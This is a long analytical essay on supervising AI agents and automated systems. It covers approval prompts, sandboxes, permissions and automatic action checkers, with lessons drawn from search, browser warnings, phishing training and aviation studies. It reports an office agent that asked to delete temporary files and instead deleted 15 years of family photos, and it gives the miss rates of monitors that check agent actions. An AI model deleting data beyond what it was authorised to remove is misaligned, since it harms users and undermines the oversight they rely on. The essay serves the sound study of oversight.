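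The 93% figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts concern a harmful action. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. The table shows three imaginary users who each approve 930 prompts and reject 70.

| User | Harmful actions approved (of 10) | Harmless actions approved (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects every harmful action and 60 harmless ones | 0 | 930 |
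| Rejects 70 at random | about 9 | about 921 |
| Rejects only harmless actions | 10 | 920 |

All three have a 93% approval rate, but the first prevents every accident and the third prevents none. People can have good reasons to reject harmless actions, such as preferring another approach. To measure carelessness, researchers would need the share of harmful actions that users approve, which is the overreliance rate for prompts. Anthropic hasn't published that figure. The average also mixes new users with experienced ones, who supervise differently.

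Automatic reviewers don't get tired, but OpenAI's reviewer for its Codex agent also approved nearly all the actions it assessed, about 99%, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

The ways people avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had set Codex to allow every command beginning with "python". Python is a general programming language, so this rule permits almost anything. Other users switched to a mode with no prompts at all. These users are programmers at an AI company, so most of them probably knew what they were allowing.

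Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they approved commands without examining them, and one watched YouTube while the agent worked. Several said they checked less when little was at stake, which is often sensible. In an experiment, 36 people then supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily caught faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. The experiment tested the review of finished code rather than approval prompts. But a prompt appears before the action, so there can be no visible failure to alert the user.

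Such experiments may not reflect behaviour at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical studies of oversight use artificial tasks, and that research on how people actually supervise AI systems is only beginning.

Paying attention may not prevent harm either. In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop. dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* reports that the agent asked permission to delete "temporary Microsoft Office files", and he agreed. It then deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos. According to Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, the agent wrote afterwards that the deletion was caused by a script that should have removed an empty folder. Davidov recovered the photos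 through an iCloud feature after calling Apple.

It was reasonable for Davidov to agree to delete temporary files, and reading the prompt more carefully might not have helped. A plain-language description can differ from the command the agent runs, and most people can't understand the command. Anthropic says programmers can usually judge a command, but nobody should expect office workers to. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists AI as the main cause of the accident, which seems fair, though Davidov had also given the agent access to photos it didn't need.

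### What other safeguards ask of the user

Each alternative to constant prompts still leaves the user something to do.

| Safeguard | What the user has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated workspace | Choose the folders and websites the agent can use | Damage inside those folders |
| Undo and backups | Keep copies the agent can't delete, and know how to restore them | Leaked data, sent messages, lost time |
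| Narrow permissions | Decide what the job needs, unless the product decides | Damage through permitted actions |
| Automatic check | State the limits of the task, and review risky work | Harmful actions that the check allows |

An isolated workspace, or sandbox, confines the agent to certain folders and network connections and lets it work within those limits without asking. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. It could also make the remaining prompts more informative. If 10 of 1,000 prompts were for harmful actions and the sandbox removed 840 prompts for harmless ones, 10 of the remaining 160 would be for harmful actions, or about 6% instead of 1%.

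The user still has to set the right limits on what the agent can access. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent can change any project folder it has permission to write to, and can leak data it can read if it has network access. Claude Cowork runs in an isolated workspace too, but that can't protect photos in a folder the user has shared with it. Isolating Grigorev's laptop wouldn't have saved his database either, because the job required access to his cloud account.

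Backups require less judgement at the time but more preparation. Lemkin, Grigorev and Davidov all got their data back, though none of them knew at first that they could. Replit now lets users restore their code and test database together to an earlier checkpoint, and offers scheduled backups on paid plans. Grigorev had assumed his backups would survive the loss of the database. He now keeps some where Terraform can't delete them, and a program restores a copy every night to test that it works, precautions few home users would take.

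Narrow permissions can prevent accidents. Claude Cowork has a setting that lets the agent read and change files in a folder but not delete them, which would probably have saved Davidov's photos. But the user has to know about the setting and think to use it. Replit requires less of its users. Its documentation says that the agent can't modify the live database. Changes to the structure of the test database, such as removing a column, reach the live one only when the user publishes the app. Replit then flags changes that could remove data and asks for approval. This prompt appears less often than one for every command would, and it shows the user what they could lose.

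Permissions are harder to set automatically for an agent that accepts any request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that predict which permissions a task needs. One withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another in 11%. The product then has to ask the user for more access or let the task fail, so setting permissions automatically doesn't remove every interruption.

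### An automatic check on risky actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks each action before it runs, except for routine steps such as reading a file. The check covers what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. If the second model blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way to continue, and after repeated blocks the product prompts the user.

In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary use of Claude Code and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A vague request can therefore cause errors by the check as well as the agent.

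The second result is much less certain than the first. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also may not be typical. It came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so it leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed. Anthropic's employees may also give their agents different work, and clearer instructions, than the public does.

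The check's effect depends on how often agents overstep. If they overstep once in every 1,000 actions, 10,000 actions would include 10 oversteps. At the measured rates, the check would stop about eight of them and miss about two, while wrongly blocking about 40 harmless actions. Only about one block in six would be justified, so asking the user about every block would produce mostly false alarms. This is a good reason to let the agent try another way first.

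OpenAI's check for Codex removes even more interruptions. In an example from the company's internal use, 10,000 actions would have produced 720 requests for approval. The check approved 713 of these and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In a separate test, the check caught 90.3% of overstepping actions. OpenAI generated those actions artificially, so the result doesn't show that its check is better than Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues say the check doesn't guarantee security.

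Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the check replaces. Anthropic considers the check a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise let the agent run without approval, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every approval prompt carefully. A user who stops more than 83% of harmful actions would do better than the check did in the test, and a tired user who approves nearly everything would do much worse. Anthropic says the check is not a substitute for careful human review where a mistake could damage important systems.

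## What users learned from search engines, browser warnings and phishing training

Long before chatbots, search engines gave the public a text box that accepts any request. Most people have learned to use search engines through practice rather than lessons, but practice does not seem to have been enough to make them safe users. In experiments, people are fairly good at picking relevant links. But even well-educated users often misjudge whether a source deserves trust, and people who search online to check a false story can end up more likely to believe it. The clearest measured gains in web safety have come from changes to the software.

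### Trust in Google's ranking

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tested whether college students judged search results for themselves or relied on Google's order. The sample was only 22 students from one university, according to Techdirt's *In Google We Trust* (2007). Each student did ten search tasks while a device tracked their eye movements. One group saw the results in Google's order, a second saw them with the top two swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. The students favoured links near the top even when the text under those links was less relevant to the task. Those who got worse rankings looked at the results more carefully but still did less well.

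Techdirt defended the students, arguing that trusting Google saves time because it usually ranks relevant results first. That is reasonable, but Google's reliability may also explain why practice teaches users so little. Someone who always clicks the top link will usually succeed, and that experience doesn't prepare them for times when the ranking is bad.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 German students. With the normal order, up to 80% of first clicks went to the top result. That result still got about 55% of first clicks when the researchers moved it to second place, and about half when they moved it to the bottom. Students spent an average of 37.6 seconds on a results page with the reversed list, compared with 16.5 seconds with the normal one. Position influenced where the students looked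 more than relevance did, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked.

Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that people may have become better at searching in the decade between the two studies. They also point out that most of their participants studied library science or a related subject and may have been taught web searching. Another difference is that Pan and colleagues had five outsiders judge how relevant each result was, whereas the German students rated the results themselves after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider self-rating an improvement, but people may rate a link as more relevant because they have just clicked it. The two studies are therefore weak evidence that practice made people more skilful.

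Many of the tasks also had easily recognised answers, such as the home page of a Hamburg zoo. Health claims are harder to judge. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes three experiments in which participants rated how much they trusted search results about Covid-19. Their trust in accurate results was unrelated to rank, and they strongly distrusted misinformation even when it ranked highly. This is encouraging, but many participants had probably already heard the false claims and the rebuttals, unlike someone reading about an obscure supplement.

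### From a common symptom to a rare disease

Accurate pages can also mislead. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz (2009) used search logs to study how people's medical worries grow as they search. The title is their term for an unfounded escalation of concern about common symptoms, based on search results and other reading on the web. Digital Health's *Better search* reports that just over 8,700 users searched for one of the terms they had chosen. Around 5% of these users escalated their searches by adding words such as "chronic" or "fatal", or by moving on to more serious conditions. Some returned to the subject over several sessions.

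The logs contain no diagnoses, so some of these people may have had good reason to worry. Other users may have become frightened without typing anything that revealed it. The 5% therefore measures what people searched for, and the share with unfounded fears could be higher or lower.

A search engine can encourage needless fears about illness because it ranks pages by relevance rather than by how likely each cause is. A page about brain tumours is relevant to a search for "headache", but very few headaches come from tumours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tumours cause 1 in 10,000 of the headaches people look up, and that two of the ten results discuss tumours. A reader who treats the mix of results as a guide to the odds will overestimate the risk by a factor of 2,000. Avoiding this mistake requires knowing how common each cause is, which years of using a search engine don't teach.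 White and Horvitz held that search engine designers have a responsibility to prevent needless concern caused by their ranking.

### Leaving the page to check it

Some people do evaluate websites well. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess live websites and look up social and political issues. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study it closely, and they often fell for features that are easy to fake, such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers quickly left the page and opened new tabs to find out what other sources said about the site, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They also looked down the list of search results before choosing one, instead of clicking the first link. The fact-checkers reached better-supported conclusions in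 less time.

Historians evaluate sources for a living, and the students had presumably used the web for most of their lives, but neither kind of experience reliably led them to this fairly simple method. The fact-checkers practise it at work every day, so the comparison can't show how much a short course would help anyone else.

*Lateral reading* (Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) cites several classroom trials in which school and college students became better at evaluating online content after teachers showed them fact-checkers' strategies in person. Its own study found that college students could also learn these strategies in an online course without live classes.

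These trials are good evidence that people can learn the method, but weaker evidence that they go on to use it. A student who has to evaluate a website for a test knows that something may be wrong with it, while a parent looking for a cough remedy has no such warning and may not think to check. The same doubt applies to lessons in AI literacy.

### When looking it up backfires

Users are often told to look things up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) tested this advice in five experiments, described in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that 3,006 people rated the accuracy of recent news stories, and that those encouraged to search online first were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of people would have believed a false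 story without searching, about 36% would believe it after being encouraged to search. Four repeats gave consistent results. *New Research Suggests Online Search Can Increase Belief in Misinformation* (Iyer, 2023) reports an 18% effect even for stories that were months old, which reliable outlets had had time to correct.

Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded what people typed into Google and what results they got. More than a third of the people who looked up a false or misleading article saw misinformation in the results. About one search in ten used the article's own headline or web address, and more than half of those searches returned further misinformation. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Reliable publications had little reason to use that phrase, and 63% of searches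 that included it returned unreliable results. Researchers call such gaps in reliable coverage "data voids".

These findings are consistent with the research on lateral reading. Fact-checkers look up the publisher as well as the claim, and they choose carefully among the results. Many of Aslett's participants presumably did neither, and some searched in the false article's own words. The advice to "look it up" leaves out the parts of the method that require skill. In this study, checking poorly made some people more confident in a falsehood.

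### What search companies changed instead

Search companies have added protections that require no skill from the user. They filter out spam, meaning pages built to rank highly without offering anything useful. For many common illnesses, Google shows a panel with basic information about symptoms and treatment, and a search about suicide often brings up the number of a crisis helpline. In 2021 Google added an "About this result" panel, which describes the source of a link. The panel makes lateral reading quicker, but only for people who think to open it.

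It is hard to measure how much harm these features prevent. A person who never sees a spam page can't report how it would have harmed them, and counting the people who tap a helpline link doesn't show how many would have sought help anyway. To find out whether health panels reduce needless fear, a company could withhold them from a random group of users and compare that group with the rest, but few people would accept the same experiment with a suicide helpline. The ranking experiments give indirect reason to expect some benefit from filtering. If people favour whatever is at the top, removing bad pages from the top protects even those who don't check the results.

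Adding warnings to search results may be riskier than removing bad results. A Cornell University announcement, *Most people trust accurate search results when the stakes are high* (2024), describes research by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which warning banners could backfire. Macy, one of the researchers, called this "very alarming" and said the team still needed to learn why.

The evidence is much better for blocking dangerous websites. Chrome and Firefox rely on Safe Browsing, a Google service that lists sites that spread malware (harmful software) or engage in phishing (posing as a trusted organisation to steal passwords or other information). The browser regularly downloads this list. When a user tries to open a listed page, the browser checks with Google that the page is still listed and then covers it with a warning. Users can override the warning because the list occasionally includes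 a harmless site. When an attack is certain, the browser instead shows an error page that users cannot bypass.

### How often people ignore browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million such warnings in May and June 2013. The data came from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share statistics. The table gives the percentage of warnings that users clicked through to reach the page.

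| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection may not be private | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Earlier laboratory studies had made users look far more careless. In a 2006 study, 15 of 22 participants clicked through a connection warning without reading it. But in a later experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, for instance because they felt safe there. People at home heeded most malware and phishing warnings, and nearly all of those warnings were correct.

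Connection warnings are less reliable. They appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a secure link to the real website. Someone may be intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has set up the security certificate incorrectly. A user who has seen several false alarms has some reason to ignore the next warning.

Chrome's users ignored these warnings twice as often as Firefox's, which false alarms alone can't explain. Akhawe and Felt give several possible reasons. Chrome didn't let users bypass warnings on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so unimportant sites made up a larger share of its figures. They estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site but visited a second one nine times would have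 a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite identical behaviour. In a later experiment that Felt helped to run, the design of the warning accounted for between a third and a half of the difference.

Technical skill did not clearly make people more cautious. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. But Linux users were less likely than Windows users to ignore Chrome's malware warnings, and Akhawe and Felt didn't test whether Linux users were more skilled. Still, the result resembles the behaviour of the OpenAI programmers who let their coding agent run almost any command without asking. People who know more about computers may be more willing to trust their own judgement, whether or not it is better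 in that case.

Very few users used warnings to learn. Chrome's connection warning had a button labelled "Help me understand", which users clicked 1.6% of the time.

### A warning that worked without teaching

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tried to make Chrome's connection warning clearer and more persuasive. (SSL is a technology for encrypting web connections.) The old text told users that the website's security certificate came from an organisation their operating system didn't trust. The new text said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The new layout also steered users towards the safe choice, with a bright blue button for going back and the link for continuing hidden behind the word "Advanced".

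To test these changes, the researchers showed different versions to randomly chosen users of pre-release Chrome.

| Text | Layout | Users who stayed off the page |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The clearer text alone added only 1.2 percentage points, and the new layout with a grey background added another 26. Google released the grey version in August 2014. The share of ordinary users who stayed off the page rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, so the warning's novelty can't explain much of the change.

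Rewriting the browser warning barely improved people's understanding of it. In a survey with more than 7,500 responses, people read the text of one of five warnings and answered a question about it. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking their email might lead to malware on their computer or a hacker reading their email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, up from 37.7% with the old text but no better than guessing. Another question asked which data would be at risk on a bank's website. Only 18% correctly chose bank statements, whichever text they saw. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computers.

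Felt and colleagues mainly wanted to help people make an informed decision, and they say they failed. They also couldn't tell which warnings concerned real attacks, so the rise in safe behaviour doesn't show that people got better at telling real threats from false alarms. Some of the extra people who turned back probably gave up harmless sites with faulty certificates. This is usually acceptable for web pages, because a person who leaves a harmless page loses little. It would be worse if a chatbot's warning put people off sound advice to go to hospital.

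### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Phishing emails often reach people without any warning from the browser or email program, so employers try to teach staff to recognise them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this training among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a medical centre. The organisation randomly divided the staff into five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month over eight months in 2023. People in the control group who clicked the link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, a click led to a training page with either written tips or a question-and-answer exercise, and the content was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

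On average, the groups with training clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a relative reduction of about 9.5%. The content of the email made far more difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

The organisation also required everyone to take an annual security course. Employees who had completed it in the past month were no less likely to click than those who were overdue. Ho and colleagues couldn't compare them with people who had never taken the course, but any benefit that faded within a year should have shown up in the figures.

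The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Employees saw the training page only if they clicked on a fake email, which about one in ten did in a typical month. More than half of the visits to the page lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed the training only 24% of the time. Volunteers in one earlier laboratory study spent 15 minutes on training, which could explain why such studies found larger benefits.

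The 1.7-point figure is thus an average that includes many people who had not yet seen a training page. If a third of the employees had seen one, and the pages affected nobody else, the improvement among those who had would be about five points. That would make the training look more useful, but an employer can count only on the effect across the whole staff. An attacker may need only one click, and if training cut the click rate from 10% to 8.3%, a real phishing email sent to 1,000 employees would still get 83.

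Better phishing training might achieve more. Among employees assigned to the question-and-answer exercises, those who had completed one were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than those who hadn't. They may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because employees who completed the written tips did no better than those who skipped them. But completing an exercise meant answering every question, whereas anyone could complete the tips by scrolling to the end and clicking a button, so finishing an exercise may be a stronger sign of a careful person.

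What the lessons teach may also matter less than the reminder they provide. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which employees who received training did no better than employees who got an email warning them of consequences if they failed future tests.

### Comparing training with design

Chrome's new warning reduced the share of people who continued to a possibly unsafe page from 69.1% to 41.7%, a relative reduction of about 40%. The phishing training achieved a relative reduction of 9.5%. Both figures come from large randomised experiments in ordinary use, which makes this an unusually good comparison of design with training.

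Comparing Chrome's warnings with the hospital's phishing exercise is not entirely fair. Chrome shows a warning only after it has detected a problem, so the user just has to respond. The hospital's security staff had set up the email system to let the fake messages through, so employees had to notice the danger themselves. Redesigning a warning doesn't help against threats the software can't detect.

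A closer equivalent of phishing training would be software that detects what the employee misses. Ho and colleagues recommend two technical measures, although they didn't test either in the trial. One is a password manager, which fills in a saved password only if the website's address matches exactly. It leaves the box empty on a fake login page, even if the employee doesn't notice the wrong address. The other is a physical security key that the employee needs to log in, so a stolen password isn't enough. Both can prevent harm after someone has clicked a phishing link, but they protect passwords and would not stop a link that installs malware.

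### Where chatbots differ from search engines

A page of search results names several publishers and lets the reader compare them. When Schultheiß and colleagues put Google's best result at the bottom, about half of first clicks still went to it. A chatbot usually gives a single answer, so users have no other results to compare, and it can combine a hospital's advice with a stranger's forum post in the same confident prose. Some chatbots cite their sources, but this helps only if users open them.

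Lateral reading is also harder to apply to a chatbot. It works for websites because a publisher has a reputation, and a site that has invented one story may well have invented others. The reputation of a chatbot's developer is a much weaker guide to a particular answer, since the same model can be right about aspirin and wrong about bromide, so the user has to check the claim itself. If they copy the chatbot's wording into a search engine, they may have the same trouble as people who searched for "engineered famine".

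Blocking is less effective for chatbots for similar reasons. Once a malicious website's address is on a list, the browser can warn every later visitor. But a chatbot writes a new answer to each request, and the same answer can be safe for one reader and dangerous for another. Any list of forbidden sentences that protected the man with bromism would also have withheld correct information from chemists.

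Chatbots have an advantage over search engines because they can ask questions. When someone's searches move from headaches to brain tumours, a search engine has only a few typed words to work with, whereas a chatbot could ask how long the headaches have lasted and explain that a tumour is rarely the cause. This potential went largely unused in the Oxford experiment, where people with a chatbot did worse at naming conditions than people without one.

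A search engine also leaves the next steps to the user. Someone who wants to buy a cheap phone has to choose a shop, look at its page and type in a card number, and at each step they may notice something wrong or their browser may warn them. An agent can do all of this after a single request. If it chooses a fraudulent shop, the user may not see the web address until the payment has gone through.

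## What training did for pilots, plant operators and drivers

Pilots and plant operators supervised automated systems for decades before the public had AI agents, and they had training for the job. Experiments on this kind of work suggest that warning people about failures is not enough to make them notice one. People get much better at noticing failures after they have experienced one, but mostly failures of the same kind. Drivers of partly automated cars usually get far less preparation, and some of them pay less attention to the road as they get used to the system.

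### Errors of omission and commission

In the standard experiment, a person does a job with an automated aid that is nearly always right, and also has instruments that show the true state of the system. At some point the aid fails, and the researchers count how many people miss the failure. A person who does nothing about a problem because the aid gave no alarm makes an error of omission, and a person who follows the aid's wrong advice makes an error of commission.

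Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, ran an experiment on a simulated flight. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that half of the 80 student volunteers had a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only their flight instruments did better than those with the computer, by a large margin according to Aviation Today.

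Aviation Today took the result as a warning about modern cockpits, but a pilot with an imperfect aid may still do better overall than a pilot without one, because the aid is usually right. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on an aircraft. Pilots made more correct decisions with an accurate aid than with none. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than with none, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice reduced performance more when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

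Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots decide correctly 80% of the time alone, 95% of the time with right advice and 50% of the time with wrong advice. If the aid is right in a share p of cases, it helps overall when:

0.95p + 0.50(1 − p) > 0.80

This works out to p > 2/3. An aid that is right 99% of the time would therefore be a clear improvement, although its users would do badly in the other 1% of cases.

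### What practice does

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little. It is closely related to automation bias, a tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

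Practice with an aid that keeps working gives people little reason to check it. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which each correct result increases people's trust, so they check less, and because the skipped checks usually do no harm, they skip more. Failures have the opposite effect, and a single failure changes behaviour more than a single success does.

Practice can also reduce the effort of checking without making the checks less conclusive. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, most of them with an aid that diagnosed faults. Over time, the students with an aid looked at fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still looking at more than 90% of those they needed to confirm a diagnosis.

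The students were less careful with the most complex faults, which they could confirm only by trying out control actions as well as reading gauges. Those whose aid also carried out the repair were especially likely to skip these steps. When the researchers took the aids away, those students had not improved at controlling a faulty system by hand, whereas the other groups had. Bainbridge (1983) explained that manual skill matters because operators have to take over when something is probably wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual.

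### Warning trainees and showing them a failure

Researchers have used the same simulated spacecraft to compare two kinds of training. When something breaks, the aid normally raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges. Each click shows a gauge's reading for ten seconds, so the software can record which gauges each person looked at.

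Bahner, Hüper and Manzey warned all their trainees that the diagnostic aid could fail, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid indicated no fault. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the 24 participants, about five people, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is too few to show whether the training prevented such errors.

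*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) analysed the results of 23 engineering students who used a diagnostic aid. All of them had heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they knew about both. The other half trained with an aid that worked perfectly. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis, a kind of failure neither group had met in training.

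| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned, and experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The warning alone left most people unprepared for the first missed alarm. It may still have helped a little, but the experiment had no group without a warning to compare against. After one failure in the test, the students who had only heard the warning did nearly as well as the others. The training therefore helped mainly by letting people make their first mistake where it did no damage.

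Experience of missed alarms did not protect anyone from the aid's wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this, because people who can tell which function of a system is unreliable don't have to distrust the whole system. But trainers then have to demonstrate a failure of every function that matters. That was possible for this aid because it had only two functions that could fail, the alarm and the diagnosis.

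A larger experiment shows that seeing an automated aid give a wrong diagnosis can keep people from following a later one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students who had all learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a 45-minute test of that skill. The researchers told them to check every diagnosis because the aid was not perfect. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, 9 (20.4%) followed this last diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%).

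The students made only 11 errors in total, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The early failure also came in the same session as the final one, at most about two hours before it, so the experiment didn't test whether the lesson would last for a month. Still, both groups were told to check, and one in five of the students who hadn't experienced an early failure followed advice they knew how to disprove.

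### People who check and still miss the error

In the experiment with 56 students, 18 followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The students who caught the error spent much longer on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no more time on these readings than usual, even though they had opened some or all of them.

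Reichenbach and colleagues tried to find out why by stopping the simulation after the final diagnosis and asking people what they had seen. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong advice, 6 had not checked everything. The other 5 had, but 4 of them seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues mention similar behaviour among pilots in a simulator, who looked at the display showing the flight computer's mode and still got the mode wrong.

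This makes training harder to evaluate. A course might get people to open more gauges, or click on more of a chatbot's sources, without making them better at noticing a contradiction. Only a test that contains a real error can show whether they would catch one.

More instruction may not help people who already do what the instructions require. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" partly for this reason. They argue that it can mislead people about why errors happen, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, don't address all the causes. Their example is alerting software in health care, where a user can miss a problem that the software failed to flag. A manager who attributes every such error to excessive trust may send staff on a course when it would be better to give them fewer tasks or make contradictory evidence easier to see.

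### Why rare failures catch people out

People get less experience with a system's failures when the system is more reliable. Slides on the National Academies' website describe, as an example, a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time across all users but that a typical user never encounters. The table assumes that everyone uses a tool 100 times and that failures are independent.

| Failure rate | Users who have seen no failure after 100 uses | Share of all failures that are a user's first |
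|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 20% |
| 1% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 95% |

Most failures of the least reliable tool, which fails 5% of the time, happen to people who have already seen one, but nearly all failures of the most reliable tool, which fails 0.1% of the time, happen to people who have not. People facing their first failure do worst in the spacecraft experiments. In Reichenbach's experiment, users followed wrong advice 20.4% of the time at their first failure and 4.5% of the time afterwards. At those rates, users would follow about 8% of the wrong advice from the least reliable tool and about 20% from the most reliable one.

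The more reliable tool would still be much safer, leading to about 200 errors per 10,000 users, compared with about 3,800 for the other. The calculation also assumes that people find out about every failure. Operators of the simulated spacecraft do, because a wrong repair leaves the warning light on, but somebody who accepts a wrong answer about tax may never find out.

Whether people have seen an aid fail may matter more than how many times they have seen it succeed. Reichenbach and colleagues expected people to make more errors after a diagnostic aid had given 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed its wrong advice after five correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20. The difference was the opposite of what the researchers expected, but it was not statistically significant. Trust did rise over the longer session, so people's stated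 trust may be a poor guide to what they will do when the aid is wrong.

### Drivers who could use the automation as they liked

Carmakers have given partial automation to people who have a driving licence but usually no training in supervising a machine. These systems steer within a lane and control the speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them from crash-prevention features such as automatic emergency braking, which have repeatedly reduced crashes. Carmakers offer partial automation mainly for comfort and convenience. Federal investigators have found that inattention played a major role in several fatal crashes of cars with partial automation.

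The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without automation. But the trial had only ten drivers. A later analysis found that even in the second half of the month, they had both hands off the wheel for only 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist.

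*Rinse and repeat* compares those ten drivers (group A) with two new groups. All 29 drivers had about 90 minutes of individual training before the trial, including a motorway drive with a researcher. Groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits and where it works, while group C heard mainly about its benefits. The table shows the share of motorway driving time drivers spent on distracting activities such as eating or using a phone.

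| Group | Without automation, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Without automation, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, told about limits | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B, told about limits | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C, told about benefits | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first half of the month, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second half their distraction with it more than tripled. The lesson about limits may have worked for two weeks and then worn off. But the groups also drove cars with different versions of the software, and the researchers recruited group C from people who did more motorway driving. Any of these differences could explain why group C was so distracted from the start.

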